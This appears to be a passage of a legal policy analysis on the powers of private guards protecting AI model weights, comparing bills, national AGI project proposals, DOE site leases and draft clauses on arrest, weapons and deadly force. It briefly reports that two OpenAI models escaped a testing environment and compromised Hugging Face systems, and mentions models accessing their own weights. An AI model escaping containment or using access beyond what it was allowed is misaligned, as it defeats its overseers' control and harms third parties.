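Under most of these texts, the heaviest duties also depend on a company's revenue. California and New York set the threshold at $500 million a year. The Great American AI Act draft has two thresholds, $50 million and $500 million. The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold at $500 million in the previous calendar year and counts only revenue from the covered technology.

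The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer must have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would not count as large.

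Such revenue limits make sense for audits and reports, which a small company may not be able to afford. They make less sense for security, because a model can be worth stealing even if it has no customers. A company with little revenue may also have a weaker guard force. But Congress may want as few private armed forces as possible, and a revenue test would limit their number.

### Capability tests and official designation

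A capability test comes closest to measuring what a thief could do with stolen weights, which is the reason for guarding them, but someone has to run the tests. S. 5061, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST to develop them. NIST, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would each choose members, and the Commerce Secretary would add outside experts. The board would reassess the tests periodically as models changed.

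The bill's main duty would be for a company to give the NSA access to a covered model, including the weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before releasing it. The company would have no duty to submit the model during training and internal use, when the weights may be most valuable to a competitor. A guard law would have to apply much earlier, probably before anyone had finished testing the model's abilities.

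A company could also dispute the NSA's test results. S. 5061 requires NIST to let companies contest whether they must register a model, but it has no process for settling disputes over the test results, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A guard can't wait until such a dispute ends to learn whether an arrest is lawful. The phrase "could be modified" adds to the uncertainty because it may cover a model that is harmless now.

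S. 4656, introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand in June 2026, avoids much of this uncertainty by having the Secretary of Defense decide whether a model has "significant national security relevance" because of its scale, capability, operational use or potential for misuse. The Secretary could designate even an efficient model that used little computation. But the four factors are so broad that one Secretary could designate nearly every commercial model and the next could designate none.

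Another difference is that the Secretary would designate models under S. 4656, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission designates facilities under section 161A. The Secretary could therefore designate a model without anyone deciding which of the buildings that hold it should have guards with special powers.

### What companies would have to report

The reporting rule in S. 4656 may be the bill's most useful part for guards. Contractors that develop or provide a designated model would have to tell the Defense Department about a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The rule would also cover credible evidence of an attempted theft, and attempts by a foreign adversary to get in through compromised employees. The department would notify the Armed Services Committees within seven days.

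The reporting rule has a gap at shared sites. The bill counts hosting contracts as covered contracts, but it requires a company to report only if it "develops or provides" a frontier model. A company that just rents out the servers might argue that it does neither, even though its guards could be the first to see an intruder.

Other reporting rules would reveal less about physical threats. The Great American AI Act draft allows 15 days to report unauthorized access to weights, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would not cover an intruder whom guards stopped at the fence, since that person never reached the weights. California's SB 53 also allows 15 days, but it counts access to weights or their theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy could therefore copy a model without triggering the law's reporting requirement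 if no one was hurt. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

SB 53 mostly addresses very large harms. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, covers only harms involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is sensible for a law on dangerous models, but a guard law also has to cover thefts whose consequences nobody can yet predict.

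### Definitions based on the size of a data center

The 2024 bill is unusual because it defines a place as well as a model. A covered data center is a set of machines in one location that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, including machines connected at more than 100 gigabits per second for training. A site at this threshold, running at full speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The definition therefore covers sites that could train a covered model in a few weeks. Reaching the threshold would take roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the number format.

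The 2024 bill would require a data center's owner to report only its name and the facility's location, while the developer would have to follow cybersecurity standards to protect the weights. The government would have a list of large data centers and a list of developers, but these two requirements would not show which developer's weights were in which building.

Warner's S. 5054, a separate bill on data center taxes and disclosure, uses another definition. It covers sites that demand at least 25 megawatts of power, whether or not they do any AI work. According to King & Spalding, owners would have to report their water and electricity use, backup power capacity and the fuel they store on site, and federal agencies would publish the information every year. Neighbors have good reasons to want this information, but it could also help someone planning to cut a data center's power, so Congress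 might want to withhold some details about sites it considers important enough to guard.

The tax part of S. 5054 defines an AI data center as one with at least one graphics processor and at least 20 percent of the facility in use for AI. The bill doesn't specify how to calculate the 20 percent. If it is measured by floor area, a large building with a single locked hall of frontier weights might not qualify if its other tenants ran ordinary websites.

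### Rented halls

When a developer runs its model on a cloud company's machines in a rented data hall, the guards at the gate may work for a contractor hired by the landlord. The laws and bills that define developers don't cover that contractor.

The AI Kill Switch Act is slightly broader. It covers a company that operates the technology and offers it to others through a hosted service, so a cloud company selling access to the model might qualify, but the landlord would not. Even the 2024 bill might not cover the landlord, because it defines a data center as a set of machines, and the landlord owns only the building. If several tenants' machines together exceeded 10^20 operations per second, it would be unclear who owned the covered data center.

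A developer can solve part of this problem in its lease by requiring background checks or more guards. But it can't give the landlord's guards a federal power that Congress has given only to developers' employees. The guard at the front gate could then have to let a thief drive away while a colleague with arrest powers was still coming from the hall upstairs.

### Copies at many inference sites

Developers need a great deal of computing in a few places to train a model, but inference, or running the finished model, can happen at many smaller sites. Each site needs a usable copy of the weights. Four servers, each with eight H100s, have enough memory for a two-terabyte model. Those 32 chips provide less than a thousandth of the computing power in the 2024 bill's data center test.

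A guard law based on that test would cover the large training site and leave out the small inference site, although a thief could steal the same weights from either. It would also miss a storage vault that held a copy of the weights but no chips. Section 1513 is better suited to guarding weights because it covers storage and hosting without setting a minimum size.

If the statute covered every copy of a model's weights, a popular model running at 60 sites would mean 60 private forces with police powers, some of them in ordinary office parks. Congress could instead let companies reserve the powers for sites where an intruder could get a readable copy, and require encryption and tamper-resistant hardware at the others. That would give companies a reason to keep their most valuable weights in fewer places.

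Officials would still need to know where the copies were. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, which they can't do reliably without tracking every copy under their control. The bill doesn't require companies to give the government a list of sites. If Congress required one, it should be confidential because attackers could use it to find targets.

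Lieu and his cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform company (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill's definition of a loss of control includes a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. Arrest powers would not help a guard in that case because there would be no person to arrest, though someone at the site might still have to disconnect the machines.

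### Weights that anyone can download

Some companies publish their weights, and guarding published weights against theft has no purpose because nobody needs to break into a building to get a copy. A test based only on computation would still cover a published model if it was large enough.

California's law avoids this by requiring large developers to describe how they secure "unreleased" weights. The Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act use "nonpublic" instead. That word is better for a guard law because developers release many models to customers, such as through a website, without publishing the weights. Those weights may be among a company's most closely held secrets.

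A guard law would also have to account for changes in whether a model's weights are secret. A model that a company intends to publish in June is still secret in May, and someone may want to steal it early. A company may also train a published model further on secret data and keep the new weights private. Those weights would be worth protecting even though most of what went into them was public.

A data center that runs a model with published weights could still be sabotaged. A hospital or bank might depend on it, and a fire there would do as much harm as a fire at any other data center. But the government would be guarding it for the service it provides. Congress would have to decide whether to protect important data centers in general, which would be a much larger program than one for secret weights.

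### The regulators these bills would create

Section 1513 needs no new regulator because the Defense Department can enforce it through contracts, as it does with CMMC. The department can't do this with a company that doesn't sell to it. Under S. 5061, NIST would define risky models, the NSA would examine them, and the Attorney General would enforce the rules, with fines starting at $100,000 a day. None of the three would be an obvious choice to inspect a private guard force every year.

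Homeland Security may be better suited to that job. The AI Kill Switch Act would let it issue subpoenas, investigate companies and inspect sites to check that they had obeyed an emergency order. The department's Federal Protective Service also oversees contract guards at federal buildings, and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, inspected security at high-risk chemical plants until Congress let that program lapse in 2023. PolicyRisk recorded a new cosponsor for the AI Kill Switch Act in October.

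Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private inspectors, called "independent verification organizations," to assess how very large developers manage catastrophic risks. An organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. These rules are stricter than those for the mock attacks at nuclear plants, where the industry's trade group supplies one of the attacking teams.

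Private inspectors could test a company's encryption or check that its guards had trained properly, but they would be a poor choice to decide which guards could arrest people, because arrest is a public power. This objection applies more strongly to the self-regulatory body that leading AI companies have proposed, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. Such a body might write good security standards, but it would answer partly to the companies whose guards it supervised.

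The Great American AI Act draft would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years. Among many other tasks, the center would publish voluntary guidance on physical security and cybersecurity. It would not be well suited to running a guard program, because its authority would expire after three years and governments could not use information that companies shared with it to regulate those companies.

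The draft's most useful provision for a guard law is probably the study it would require from GAO, Congress's audit agency. GAO would have a year to report on the physical and digital measures that protect the weights of highly capable models, and on whether those measures are adequate. If GAO visited the sites and asked who employed the guards, what they carried and how long the police took to arrive, Congress could find out whether the guards lacked any legal power they needed.

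## Proposals for government-backed AI projects and what they say about guards

The best-known proposals for a government-backed AI project call for much stronger physical security than companies have now, but their public text doesn't settle what guards may legally do. It includes no arrest powers for guards and no rule on when they may shoot. The proposals deal mostly with secrecy, hacking and the vetting of researchers, and seem to assume that government involvement would settle the guards' legal powers, which is only partly right. Guards who protect government property for the Energy Department can already have arms and arrest powers, but a government-backed project could easily leave the weights, the building and the guards in private hands.

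### Three calls for a national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Aschenbrenner predicted that the U.S. government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, largely because companies can't keep out a determined foreign state. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that even if the companies ran a crash security program, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could cut the chance of theft below 10 percent.

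That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to the news site MeriTalk. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give the project priority for supplies. A freelance journalist's reply, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, called the evidence for such a race "threadbare."

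The most detailed plan came from the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose firm, Gladstone AI, advises the government on AI security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is about how the government could back the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at every task. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and data center executives.

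The table shows how far each plan deals with guards. "Implied" means that the plan doesn't mention something but would be hard to carry out without it.

| | *Situational Awareness* | U.S.-China commission | Harris and Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Present: sites that train or run the models | Implied: companies with project contracts | Present: the project's data centers and research sites |
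| Arms | Implied by an onsite response team | Absent | Implied by the need to resist sabotage |
| Arrest | Absent | Absent | Absent from the unredacted text |
| Deadly force | Absent | Absent | Absent from the unredacted text |
| Training | Absent | Absent | Mock attacks on sites, but no standards for guards |
| Oversight | Implied by government control | Absent | Implied: the Energy Department would monitor security |

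### An onsite response team

Aschenbrenner's essays come closest to describing a protective force. They call for data centers with "physical security on par with most secure military bases," including cleared personnel, fortifications, extensive surveillance and an "onsite response team." The team would presumably carry guns, because Aschenbrenner thinks China might eventually use special operations strike teams against American AI projects.

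A company could provide everything on that list even if its guards had only a private citizen's power of arrest. It could copy a military base's fences and cameras, but not its legal status. The people guarding a base are mostly troops or government police, working on government land under the Defense Department's rules on force.

*IV. The Project*, a later essay in the series, lists the physical security of AGI data centers among the things that only the government can ultimately provide. That could mean federal guards or soldiers. The Posse Comitatus Act generally forbids using the military to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The military can defend its own bases, but soldiers would probably need authority from Congress to routinely search and arrest a company's employees at a private data center.

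Aschenbrenner also wants the same protection for inference sites, which would take a far larger force than guarding a single national laboratory.

Other writers also describe the guards without describing their powers. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that armed guards control entry to many of the sealed facilities where the government handles secret intelligence, and argues that an AI Manhattan Project would need more security than most of those facilities have. Some former officials and lawyers told Bloomberg Government that data centers should perhaps be secured more like nuclear plants. But copying those plants would leave an AI company's guards without federal arrest powers.

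### What the Gladstone team found and redacted

In November 2024 the Harrises and a group of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals toured a data center that held a large technology company's AI servers. They found that security was strict in some areas, such as photography in the server halls, but weak in others.

One former operator estimated an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The Harrises put the value of the facility at about $2 billion and the cost of the remedy at a few hundred thousand dollars. These are estimates from a single visit, and nobody tested the attack. If they are roughly right, the owner should pay for the building work before paying for a larger guard force.

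Harris and Harris replaced many passages with asterisks and randomized the length of the gaps, so readers can't tell how much is missing. Their recommendation on physical security breaks off while describing something the government should help develop. The personnel chapter breaks off after mentioning "executive authorities and other tools" for dealing with researchers who fail vetting. The first gap is more likely to concern defenses against sabotage, and the second employment, but either could mention guards.

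The readable part of the personnel chapter deals with researchers. The Harrises want close checks on researchers' families and travel, continuous monitoring, and reviews of researchers' personal phones and laptops. They mention guards only in passing elsewhere. They would put data centers on undeveloped land far from cities, staff them with "cleared contractors," and use "high-end professional security services" to help control access.

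The government may not have investigated a person described as "cleared." The Harrises think that official clearances take too long and that good private firms could do the checks better and faster. That may be true for engineers, but private vetting would be an odd way to choose guards with arrest powers, because a company hired by the guard's employer would be deciding whom to trust with public authority.

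### Remote sites and secret records

Harris and Harris favor remote sites because strangers are easier to notice there and an attack would hurt fewer people nearby. But police also take longer to reach a remote site, so a guard might have to hold a suspect for an hour there, compared with perhaps ten minutes in a city. The rules on detention would therefore matter more.

They also worry that local records and freedom-of-information requests could reveal sensitive details about a site. But the public might learn from the same kinds of records that guards had shot someone. Congress could keep floor plans and guard schedules secret while requiring the project to disclose every arrest and shooting.

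The Harrises argue that a project racing a rival can't protect its weights without protecting its data center from destruction. If saboteurs disabled the secure site, the project would have to stop or move its work somewhere less secure, where the weights would be easier to steal. The guards at the fallback site would need their powers on the day the weights arrived, so a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's for special weapons would be too slow. Officials could approve backup sites in advance or issue temporary designations.

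The Harrises don't expect any site to be impenetrable. They want to make attacks difficult enough that the United States can trace them to a foreign government and threaten to retaliate. That is a good argument for arrest powers, because a saboteur captured alive can provide much better evidence of a government's involvement than one who is killed.

### The guards' employer and the weights' owner

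Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the government to take over the AI companies outright. The companies might instead work for the Defense Department, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it. Either arrangement would do little to expand the guards' authority, because a company's guards don't generally gain federal arrest powers when it does defense work. The commission's multiyear contracts would have the same limitation.

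Harris and Harris suggest that if one department oversees the project, it should be the Energy Department, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. One option in their report is for the department to sponsor a consortium of federally funded research and development centers. Most of the national laboratories are such centers, and contractors run them for the government.

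This would be the most useful arrangement for guards, because a data center at a national laboratory, with government-owned servers, could come under section 161k without any new law.

The Harrises think companies should run the project day to day and private investors should share in its profits. The companies might therefore insist on owning the models, which would leave the guards without clear authority to arrest someone who stole only the weights.

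The government could try to solve this by taking ownership of the copy at the laboratory, but courts have disagreed about whether the federal law against stealing government property covers information when the thief takes no physical object. A statute that named model weights would therefore be safer than a contract clause that gave the government ownership.

The Harrises would have the government pay for security directly, because they believe investors have too little reason to do so. The Energy Department would monitor security but leave most daily decisions to the companies. Y-12 divided responsibility for security similarly before the 2012 break-in, and its broken equipment is a good reason to let whoever pays for the guards order repairs.

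Even a project entirely under federal control would need rules for its guards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features for such a project, none of which concerns guards. Under the proposal, Congress would give an expert board the legal authority to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model. The board's members would be experts on AI risk, so they might not be the best people to review a shooting by a guard.

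Another feature is a division that would prepare responses to crises, including the theft of weights. A guard at the gate would have to act in the first few minutes, before any call to the White House, so the division's plan would need to specify whether that guard could close the road, search a car or hold the driver.

### Researchers who want to leave

Guards may lack the legal power to enforce some of the proposed rules for employees. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects researchers to accept "substantially reduced freedoms to leave," but does not say whether he means leaving the job, the building or the country.

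If it means the building, someone has to guard the door. A company can require employees by contract to let guards search their bags, and it can fire anyone who refuses. But it generally can't authorize guards to lock in a researcher who changes their mind and wants to leave. A guard who did so without reasonable suspicion of a crime or some other legal ground could be liable for false imprisonment.

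Harris and Harris want an executive order that would let AI companies hire and fire people based on background checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits. Guards would then have to escort out newly fired employees who still knew the company's secrets. The guards could recover a laptop or a badge, but they couldn't arrest a former employee for remembering those secrets.

The same report calls for protecting researchers who warn the government about dangerous models. Several people told the Harrises that AI companies try to stop employees from speaking to officials. Guards with broad arrest powers could block such warnings. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends protected channels for dissent, which the guards would need to know about.

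### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, able to resist attacks by the most capable foreign governments. Defense and intelligence officials would develop technical standards for them with NIST and the industry. The plan also encourages agencies to use more classified computing.

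Like the Defense Department's standards under section 1513, these could require armed guards but couldn't give them arrest powers. They also wouldn't cover a new model that the government wasn't yet using.

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department to build an AI platform for scientific research. The platform combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing. The order's security requirements cover areas such as classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. The department's existing guard forces can protect the platform when it runs at a laboratory, but when it runs in a commercial cloud, the guards may work for the cloud company or its landlord.

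The Genesis Mission may nevertheless produce some of the few models that existing nuclear law covers. NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, asked companies and universities for ideas on using AI in weapons development, including ways to develop AI with classified data. The procurement website Sweetspot summarized the request in *Request for Proposals*, its page on a related project. The weights of a model trained on secret weapon designs might contain Restricted Data, so an authorized guard could perhaps arrest someone for stealing them even if a company owned the model.

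### Private data centers on Energy Department land

In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private AI data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*). The department asked for proposals at all four between September 9 and October 31, the law firm Perkins Coie reported.

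The department later paused these solicitations for a review, according to a notice on BidPulsar, a site that lists government contracts. At least one project has since moved forward. On July 20, 2026, NNSA chose the engineering and services company Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, according to *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). The data center would use one gigawatt, and the site would have two gigawatts of generating capacity, powered first by natural gas and later by nuclear energy, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*.

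The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offers about 245 acres in two areas at Oak Ridge. The lease would cover only the land, and the government would provide no utilities or other services unless the two sides negotiated them. A tenant should therefore expect to hire its own guards or negotiate to use the department's.

One of the two areas is beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory but outside its fence. A state highway runs through the area, which has no security rules or access restrictions of its own, although some neighboring land does. The tenant would have to add its own barriers, and visitors could drive up to them on a public road.

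Savannah River seems to have tighter control of its outer boundary. According to Sweetspot, workers at a tenant's facility would not need security clearances but would have to follow the site's badge and entry rules. The government's guards could therefore check cars entering the site, while the tenant's guards controlled the data center. The two forces would need to agree on who stops a car leaving the site.

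### Whether section 161k could cover a tenant's guards

Section 161k covers a company's guards only if they work for one of the department's contractors or subcontractors, so building on the department's land isn't enough by itself. A tenant isn't obviously either. A lease is a contract in the ordinary sense, but here the company is paying for land, not doing work for the government. Sweetspot's *Request for Proposals*, a summary of the Oak Ridge papers, describes the deal as a real estate transaction, not a service contract.

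Amentum is a harder case because it already does much other work for the Energy Department. Its guards might count as a contractor's employees, but they would still have to be protecting property under the jurisdiction of the United States. The company could argue that anything on federal land qualifies. A court might instead read the phrase as covering only property the government controls, which would include the land but probably not a private company's servers.

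Even if the Secretary could authorize the guards to carry guns, they would lack clear authority to arrest someone for stealing a private company's weights. Their authority to arrest trespassers might be clearer. Section 229 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the department prohibit unauthorized entry to land under its control if it posts signs, and violations are a misdemeanor. An authorized guard who saw someone climb the fence could arrest the person for trespassing, whatever they had come to steal. The rule would not cover an engineer who had permission to be there.

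Section 229 could also make things harder for the tenant, because it lets the department forbid people to bring weapons onto its land without permission. The tenant's armed guards might need the department's approval to carry guns that state law already lets them carry. The department and the tenant should settle this in the lease, before the guards start work.

State law may matter more at Savannah River. South Carolina grants licensed guards a sheriff's arrest power. If that grant applies on the leased land, Amentum's guards could have broader arrest powers there than section 161k would give them. Whether it applies depends partly on how much authority the state kept when the federal government acquired the land.

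### What a lease could change

The Department of Energy and a tenant could agree to use the department's own guard force at the tenant's expense. Those guards would already have the right employer and training, but the problem of private property would remain. Their authority would be clearest if the government also had equipment in the building. That may happen at Oak Ridge, where the department wants projects that could meet the laboratory's own computing needs from as early as October 2028.

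According to Sweetspot, the draft lease for the land beside the laboratory would require the tenant to follow security regulations and would reserve rights of entry and security for the department. The department could use these rights to inspect the site or respond to an emergency, but the rights wouldn't give the tenant's employees any public authority.

The tenant company would also accept liability for injuries connected with its use of the land. If one of its guards shot a visitor by mistake, the company could expect to pay, even if the department had approved the guard's weapon. That gives the company a reason to train its guards carefully, but also to tell them to avoid confrontations and wait for the police.

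Existing AI data centers may be hard to bring up to the standard the Harrises want. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because their owners can't upgrade them enough. New sites on federal land avoid that problem if the builders plan for security from the start. Congress could also settle the guards' powers before a company moves its weights in.

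## The statutes compared and a draft for AI facilities, clause by clause

Congress could base much of a law for guards at AI facilities on six existing laws. They cover most of the seven questions that such a law raises, although none covers all seven in a way that suits model weights. The table includes agency regulations where a statute leaves a point to the agency.

| | Energy Department (section 161k) | Nuclear plants (section 161A) | Arizona nuclear law | NASA | Federal Reserve | Railroads |
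|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contractors' guards protecting property under federal jurisdiction | Licensees' guards protecting designated facilities or important property | Armed guards at commercial nuclear stations | Contractors' guards protecting government property | Officers protecting the Board, the Reserve Banks and their operations | Officers protecting railroads' people, property and cargo |
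| Trigger | Contract, then approval of each guard | Designation, then the company's application | Federally approved security plan | Contract, then certification of each guard | Authorization by the Board or a Reserve Bank | State commission, then notice to other states |
| Weapons | Firearms, with no list of overridden laws | Firearms, including machine guns, with a list of overridden laws | Adds none | Firearms, with no list of overridden laws | Firearms, despite "any other provision of law" | Left to the states |
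| Arrest | Crimes involving atomic energy or government property | None | Detention for the police, but not for theft alone | Federal offenses the guard sees, and other federal felonies on reasonable grounds | Federal offenses the officer sees, and felonies on Federal Reserve property on reasonable grounds | Powers of local police |
| Deadly force | To protect life, or to stop theft or sabotage of nuclear weapons and larger amounts of nuclear material | Left to state law | To protect life or prevent listed crimes, but not theft alone | Only to protect life | Left to regulations | Left to the states |
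| Training | Department's standards | Commission's standards | Commission's standards | Federal academy course | Accredited police course | Commissioning state's standards |
| Oversight | The department and its inspector general | The Commission | The Commission, for the security plan | NASA committee and investigators | Internal committees and the Board | Mainly the commissioning state |

Under all six laws, a public body approves the guards, their security plan or the rules they work under. The Attorney General must also approve the rules for guards at the Energy Department, nuclear plants, NASA and the Federal Reserve. None of the laws has an expiry date.

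The statutes differ most on custody and force. Section 161A gives guards no power to hold anyone, while railroad police have much the same powers as local officers. Only the Energy Department's rule lets guards shoot to stop a theft that threatens nobody at the scene. An AI statute could combine section 161A's designation and application system with NASA's approach to arrest and deadly force.

### Covered facilities and guards

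Congress could define a covered facility in at least three ways:

- By its contents: "a building, or part of one, where a company stores or runs a readable copy of a designated model's nonpublic weights, and any area a person must cross to leave it."
- By its size: "a data center that can perform 10^20 operations per second."
- By a list: "a facility that the Secretary has placed on a confidential list."

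Inspectors could apply the size test easily, but it would miss smaller sites and storage vaults that hold the same weights. A confidential list would hide targets from attackers. But anyone a guard stopped could not know whether the guard had the power to stop them, and a warning sign like those at nuclear plants in Arizona and Michigan would reveal that the site was on the list.

The contents test fits the danger best, but it would require officials to know where the copies are. In a shared building, it would also put other tenants' visitors under the guards' authority whenever they crossed the lobby. Congress could let guards in shared areas act only against people they reasonably believe have come from the protected hall or are trying to reach it.

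The definition of a guard matters as much as that of a building, and a workable one would be "an employee of the company, of its landlord, or of a contractor or subcontractor of either, whom the Secretary has authorized by name." This would cover the guard at a landlord's front gate without giving powers to everyone who works there. Adding "a vehicle carrying a readable copy" to the list of facilities would cover couriers.

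### The event that brings a site under the law

- License: "No company may operate a covered facility without a license from the Secretary."
- Contract: "This Act applies to a company that develops, stores or hosts a covered model under a federal contract."
- Designation and application: "The Secretary may designate classes of covered facilities. A company that operates one may apply for authority under this Act."

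A license would give the government the most control, because the Secretary could close a site whose guards behaved badly. But the United States doesn't license frontier models or the buildings that hold them, so Congress would have to create a licensing system just to decide what guards may do.

The contract wording would be the quickest to use, since the Defense Department is already writing security standards for its AI contractors. But that wording would not cover a developer's newest model until an agency bought it. The guards' powers would also end with the contract, even if the weights stayed in the same room.

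Section 161A requires designation first, then an application. Under this approach, a company that doesn't want a private armed force would not have to create one. But a company with poor security could also choose never to apply, so Congress would need a separate law if it wanted to require better protection. A purely voluntary system, with no designation, would have the same problem and would also let any company with a server room ask for police powers.

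The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization for use of enhanced weapons and preemption of firearms laws* requires a nuclear licensee to explain under oath in its application why it wants the weapons and whether its guards already use them. After the Commission accepts the application for review, the licensee must confirm that enough guards have passed the background check to fill its minimum shifts. An AI company should have to meet the same requirements, or it might win approval for a site it could not staff.

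### Weapons and preemption

- Recognition of permits: "A guard licensed to carry a firearm in one state may carry it on duty at a covered facility in another."
- Ordinary firearms: "A covered guard may possess and carry on duty any firearm or magazine that federal law allows private persons to own, notwithstanding any state or local law that prohibits it."
- Machine guns: the ordinary-firearms wording, plus "and, if the Secretary finds it necessary at that facility, a machine gun, notwithstanding section 922(o) of title 18."

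Recognition would cost the least and would suit guards who move between sites, but it would not make a rifle legal in a state that bans it.

The ordinary-firearms wording would solve that problem, which nuclear plants seem to have had. Of the seven sites that received federal permission in 2015 and 2016, four are in New York and two in California, both states with strict gun laws. The seventh is a fuel factory in Virginia. Power Magazine's *NRC Trumps Local Authorities, Authorizes Weapons for Nuclear Plant Security* reported that the approvals in New York and California followed years of review. The drawbacks of this wording are as much political as financial, because a state that had banned a weapon for everyone else would have to let a technology company's guards carry it.

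Machine guns would be a much larger step. A nuclear plant operator that wants them must submit a weapons safety assessment covering what accidental and deliberate shots could do to the plant, to people and buildings beyond the boundary, and to anyone near the firing range. A reactor usually has a wide strip of empty land around it. An AI company in an office park would find the assessment hard to pass, and it probably should be hard to pass where other people work nearby.

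The same regulation requires licensees to register these weapons in their own name, not a guard contractor's. A contractor's guard may take one off the site only if a licensee's employee goes along and directs the guard. Both rules would make sense in a rented data hall, where the guard company might change every few years.

A drafter who copied section 161A would also copy two small defects. First, the section as codified in the U.S. Code lets guards "use" weapons but omits that word from the condition that they be performing official duties. Writing "on duty" once and applying it to everything would fix this. Second, the section doesn't override the federal ban on guns near schools, section 922(q) of title 18. Guards escorting nuclear shipments must keep their machine guns loaded and ready except where that ban forbids it. The ban has exceptions, including one for people with certain permits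 from the state where the school is. A courier carrying model weights through several states might not qualify in all of them, so Congress should either add section 922(q) to the laws that the section overrides or require companies to plan routes around the ban.

Overriding a weapons ban doesn't excuse a guard from holding a state guard license. Congress could add "A covered guard needs no state license to work as a guard," which would save companies from dealing with several licensing offices. But it would also stop a state from removing a guard it had found to be violent or dishonest. A better compromise would be to require a license from the guard's home state and have other states recognize it.

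### Arrest, or detention until the police arrive

- Detention: "A covered guard who has reasonable grounds to believe that a person has committed a listed offense at a covered facility may hold the person, and any storage device, until an officer can reasonably arrive."
- Arrest: "A covered guard may arrest a person without a warrant, at a covered facility or in immediate flight from it, for a listed offense committed in the guard's presence or a listed felony that the guard has reasonable grounds to believe the person committed."
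- State commission: "A guard whom a state has commissioned as a police officer may use that authority at any covered facility of the same company."

The list should include theft of trade secrets, economic espionage, computer fraud, arson and the use of explosives. It should also include entering a covered facility without permission, which Congress would have to make a federal crime.

A power to detain would let guards stop an engineer who is leaving with a drive, the case where existing law helps them least. But courts treat a long detention by someone with public authority as an arrest, so the guard would need about as much evidence as an arrest requires. At a remote site, an officer could take a long time to arrive. The statute should therefore limit detention, perhaps to two hours. After that, the guard would have to release the person but could keep the device until an officer or a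 court decides who owns it.

The arrest wording adds the power to pursue someone who has run off the site. It also makes guards look and act more like police officers, so they would need more training and abuse by their employer would do more harm. The added power seems to be of little use to a company that mainly needs to stop people at its own exits. Whether the statute uses the detention or the arrest wording, it should include an exception for labor disputes and whistleblowers.

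The state-commission wording follows the railroad model and would let guards enforce state laws on burglary and assault, but it would not work in any state that declined to commission an AI company's guards.

### Deadly force

Congress could leave the subject out, as it did in section 161A. That would require no drafting, but a company with sites in ten states would have to teach its guards ten sets of rules, and a guard who transferred might remember the wrong set.

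NASA's rule would give every site the same standard: "A covered guard may use deadly force only on a reasonable belief that a person poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury to the guard or someone else." Most guards could learn this in an afternoon, since it is close to the self-defense law they already know. The drawback is that a guard could not shoot an unarmed thief to prevent the theft of the weights.

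A wider version would add "or that deadly force is necessary to stop the theft of weights whose loss the Secretary has found likely to cause many deaths." NASA's rule is safer. The wider version would raise the same problems of evidence and mistaken identity as any rule on shooting to protect weights, and a court could hold, after a guard had relied on it, that the Fourth Amendment did not allow deadly force in that case.

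Whichever wording it used, Congress would have to decide whether following the federal rule is a defense to a state criminal charge, and whether an injured person may sue the guard, the company or the government.

### Training

- Borrowed standard: "A covered guard must complete a course that meets the standards of a federal or state law enforcement academy."
- Agency standard: "A covered guard must complete a course that the Secretary prescribes."
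- Performance standard: "A company may choose its own training, but each guard must pass the Secretary's test every year."

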